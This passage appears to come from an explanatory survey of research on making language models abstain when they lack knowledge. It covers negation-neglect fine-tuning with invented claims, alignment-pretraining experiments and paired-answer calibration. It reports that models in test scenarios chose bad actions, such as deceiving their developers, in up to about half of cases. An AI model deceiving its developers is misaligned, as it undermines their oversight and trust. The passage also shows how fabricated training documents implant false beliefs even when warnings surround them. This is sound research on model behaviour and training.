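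In 2026, researchers reported that models often fail to do this, an effect they call negation neglect. They invented six claims, such as that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, and generated varied documents describing each as true. They then added several sentences before and after each document, warning that the story was fabricated. After fine-tuning a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on the documents for each claim, they asked it 50 questions about that claim. On average, the share of replies that treated the claim as true rose from 2.5% to 88.6%. Without any warnings, it rose to 92.4%. When they instead put the documents and warnings in the original model's prompt, the figure was 15.3%, so the model could understand the warnings but didn't learn from them.

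Repeating the warning around every sentence that mentioned the claim made little difference. Adding the true version of events, including the real winner's name, lowered the figure to 39.9%. Putting the denial inside the sentence, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold", lowered it to 0% and 7% for the two claims tested this way.

The training loss may partly explain this. Training on a sentence that describes Sheeran's victory makes those words more probable, and a warning elsewhere in the document doesn't directly reverse that. When the sentence itself says he "did not win", the model never trains on the unnegated claim.

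The researchers also showed that a model can fit such documents without accepting the claim. They fine-tuned a smaller Qwen model on documents about an invented eruption of Vesuvius, mixed with 150 questions whose answers denied the eruption or left it out. The model fitted the documents as well as one trained without those questions, but continued to deny the eruption. When they removed the questions and kept training on the documents, the model soon began to treat the eruption as real.

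In these experiments, the researchers fine-tuned models on many documents about a single claim, whereas pretraining mixes billions of documents on different subjects. Pretrained models generally know that Harry Potter is fictional, so they must learn to separate fiction from fact, perhaps because so much other text discusses the books as books. The researchers also tried to teach a model what such warnings mean by training it on examples. The results were mixed or negative, but these tests were small.

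A model might therefore learn a mistaken date for Ilse Marrow's birthday from a document that lists several, even if the document warns that they are wrong. The statement "Nobody has recorded Ilse Marrow's birthday" should be safer, since it contains no date to learn. The experiments did not test such statements.

### Describing a model that abstains

Text can also describe how an AI system behaves. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. In one version, they added synthetic documents (about 1% of the total) in which AI systems are tempted to do things such as deceive their developers, but behave well. They then asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios.

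The model chose the bad action 45% of the time without the added documents and 9% of the time with them. For scenarios the researchers had written no documents about, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. Much of the effect survived post-training. When the prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 34% without the documents and 9% with them. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of training produced most of the benefit.

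Text of this kind can shape behaviour, but the tests offered two written options and did not measure abstention. The effects could also be unpredictable. A model trained on extra documents about badly behaved AI systems chose the bad action more often than the ordinary model before post-training (51% of the time), but less often afterwards.

A search found no experiment that added refusals, expressions of uncertainty or descriptions of abstaining AI systems to pretraining text and then measured abstention. Such text could state a rule that is correct for every model, for example that an assistant gives no date when it can't recall one. To follow the rule, the model would still need its own signal of what it can recall. Stories about assistants that don't know a particular fact are riskier because the model being trained may know that fact. Fine-tuning labels made for a different model have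 the same problem.

### Learning from paired answers

The IDK token can't separate a model's ignorance from randomness in the answers because a single answer doesn't contain enough information. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) solves this problem by training a model on two independent answers to each question. The model predicts the first answer, then sees it and predicts the second. Seeing the first answer helps only if the model doesn't already know how likely each answer is, in which case it can improve its second prediction by copying.

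Suppose a model has to predict coin flips and can't tell the coins apart. In one collection, every coin is fair. In another, half the coins land heads 90% of the time and the other half 10%. A calibrated model would give heads a 50% chance on a single flip from either collection.

Two flips of the same coin reveal the difference. With fair coins, a first head leaves the chance of a second at 50%. In the mixed collection, the chance of two heads is half of 0.81 plus half of 0.01, or 0.41. After one head, the chance of another is therefore 0.41 / 0.50 = 82%. Johnson and colleagues turn this gain into two measures for an answer y:

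variance = p(y) × (p(y again) − p(y)),

confidence = p(y) / p(y again),

where p(y again) is the probability of y as the second answer when the first was also y.

| Coins the model can't tell apart | p(heads) | p(heads again) | Variance | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fair | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| Half land heads 90% of the time, half 10% | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.61 |
| Half always land heads, half always tails | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

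The square root of 0.16 is 0.4, which is how far each coin's true probability of heads (0.9 or 0.1) is from the model's prediction of 0.5. *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (2026) splits the total uncertainty into chance and ignorance. For the coins in the middle row, the total is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, of which 0.09 (0.9 × 0.1) comes from chance and 0.16 from not knowing which kind of coin it is.

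The same calculation works for Ilse Marrow's birthday. Suppose a model has trained on pairs of independent replies about many people's birthdays, where each writer gives the correct date 96% of the time and otherwise says "No idea". For Marrow, the model gives "9 March" a probability of 0.26%. If it is shown that someone else replied "9 March", the probability rises to 96%, so its confidence in that date is about 0.003. "No idea" has a probability of 4% whether or not the first writer said it, so its confidence is 1. A program that accepted only high-confidence replies would reject every date and let the model abstain. If the model were asked to name any day in March, it would give each day a probability of 1 in 31. Seeing someone else's choice wouldn't change that, so its confidence would be 1 and it could answer.

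Johnson and colleagues prove that if the model's predictions of pairs are calibrated, the share of its replies that no real answerer would give is at most one minus its average confidence. So if a program answers only when confidence is at least 0.95, at most 5% of its replies will be such errors.

The researchers tested this with a small language model trained from scratch on requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π". Correct replies included "That's an even number" as well as the digit itself. For the 2,506th digit, which the model hadn't learned, its confidence was 0.09 in a reply that spelled out "seven" and 0.53 in "That's an even number". For a random digit, those replies would be right 10% and 50% of the time. Confidence sometimes exceeded 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and occasionally reached 10,000 when a reply was garbled. The researchers therefore recommend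 rejecting replies whose confidence is far from 1 in either direction.

In another test, experts knew something the model sometimes didn't, much as Marrow's nephew knows her birthday and a model doesn't. The experts crossed a frozen lake in a simple grid world, always avoiding an unsafe patch that the model could see only half the time. Ordinary imitation would teach the model to cross at random when it couldn't see the patch. With paired demonstrations, the model rejected risky routes across the lake when the patch was hidden and went around the lake instead.

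The signal from paired answers depends on what the model knows, and ordinary chance doesn't trigger it. The model doesn't need two answers about Marrow herself, only pairs of answers to questions of the same kind. But the answers must be independent, which web text rarely guarantees. The second person to reply on a forum has often read the first reply, and if people copy one another, a model will learn to copy even where knowing more wouldn't help it. The method also compares the model with the people who answer, not with the truth, so the model can be fully confident in a mistake that most of them share.

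Two answers per question are enough to estimate how much the true probabilities vary, but not their whole distribution. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) extends the method to any number of independent answers per question, which captures more of the distribution but makes the data harder to collect. Johnson and colleagues' largest model had only 85 million parameters. For large language models, they suggest collecting pairs of answers for fine-tuning, where developers could ask two people the same question without showing either person the other's reply.
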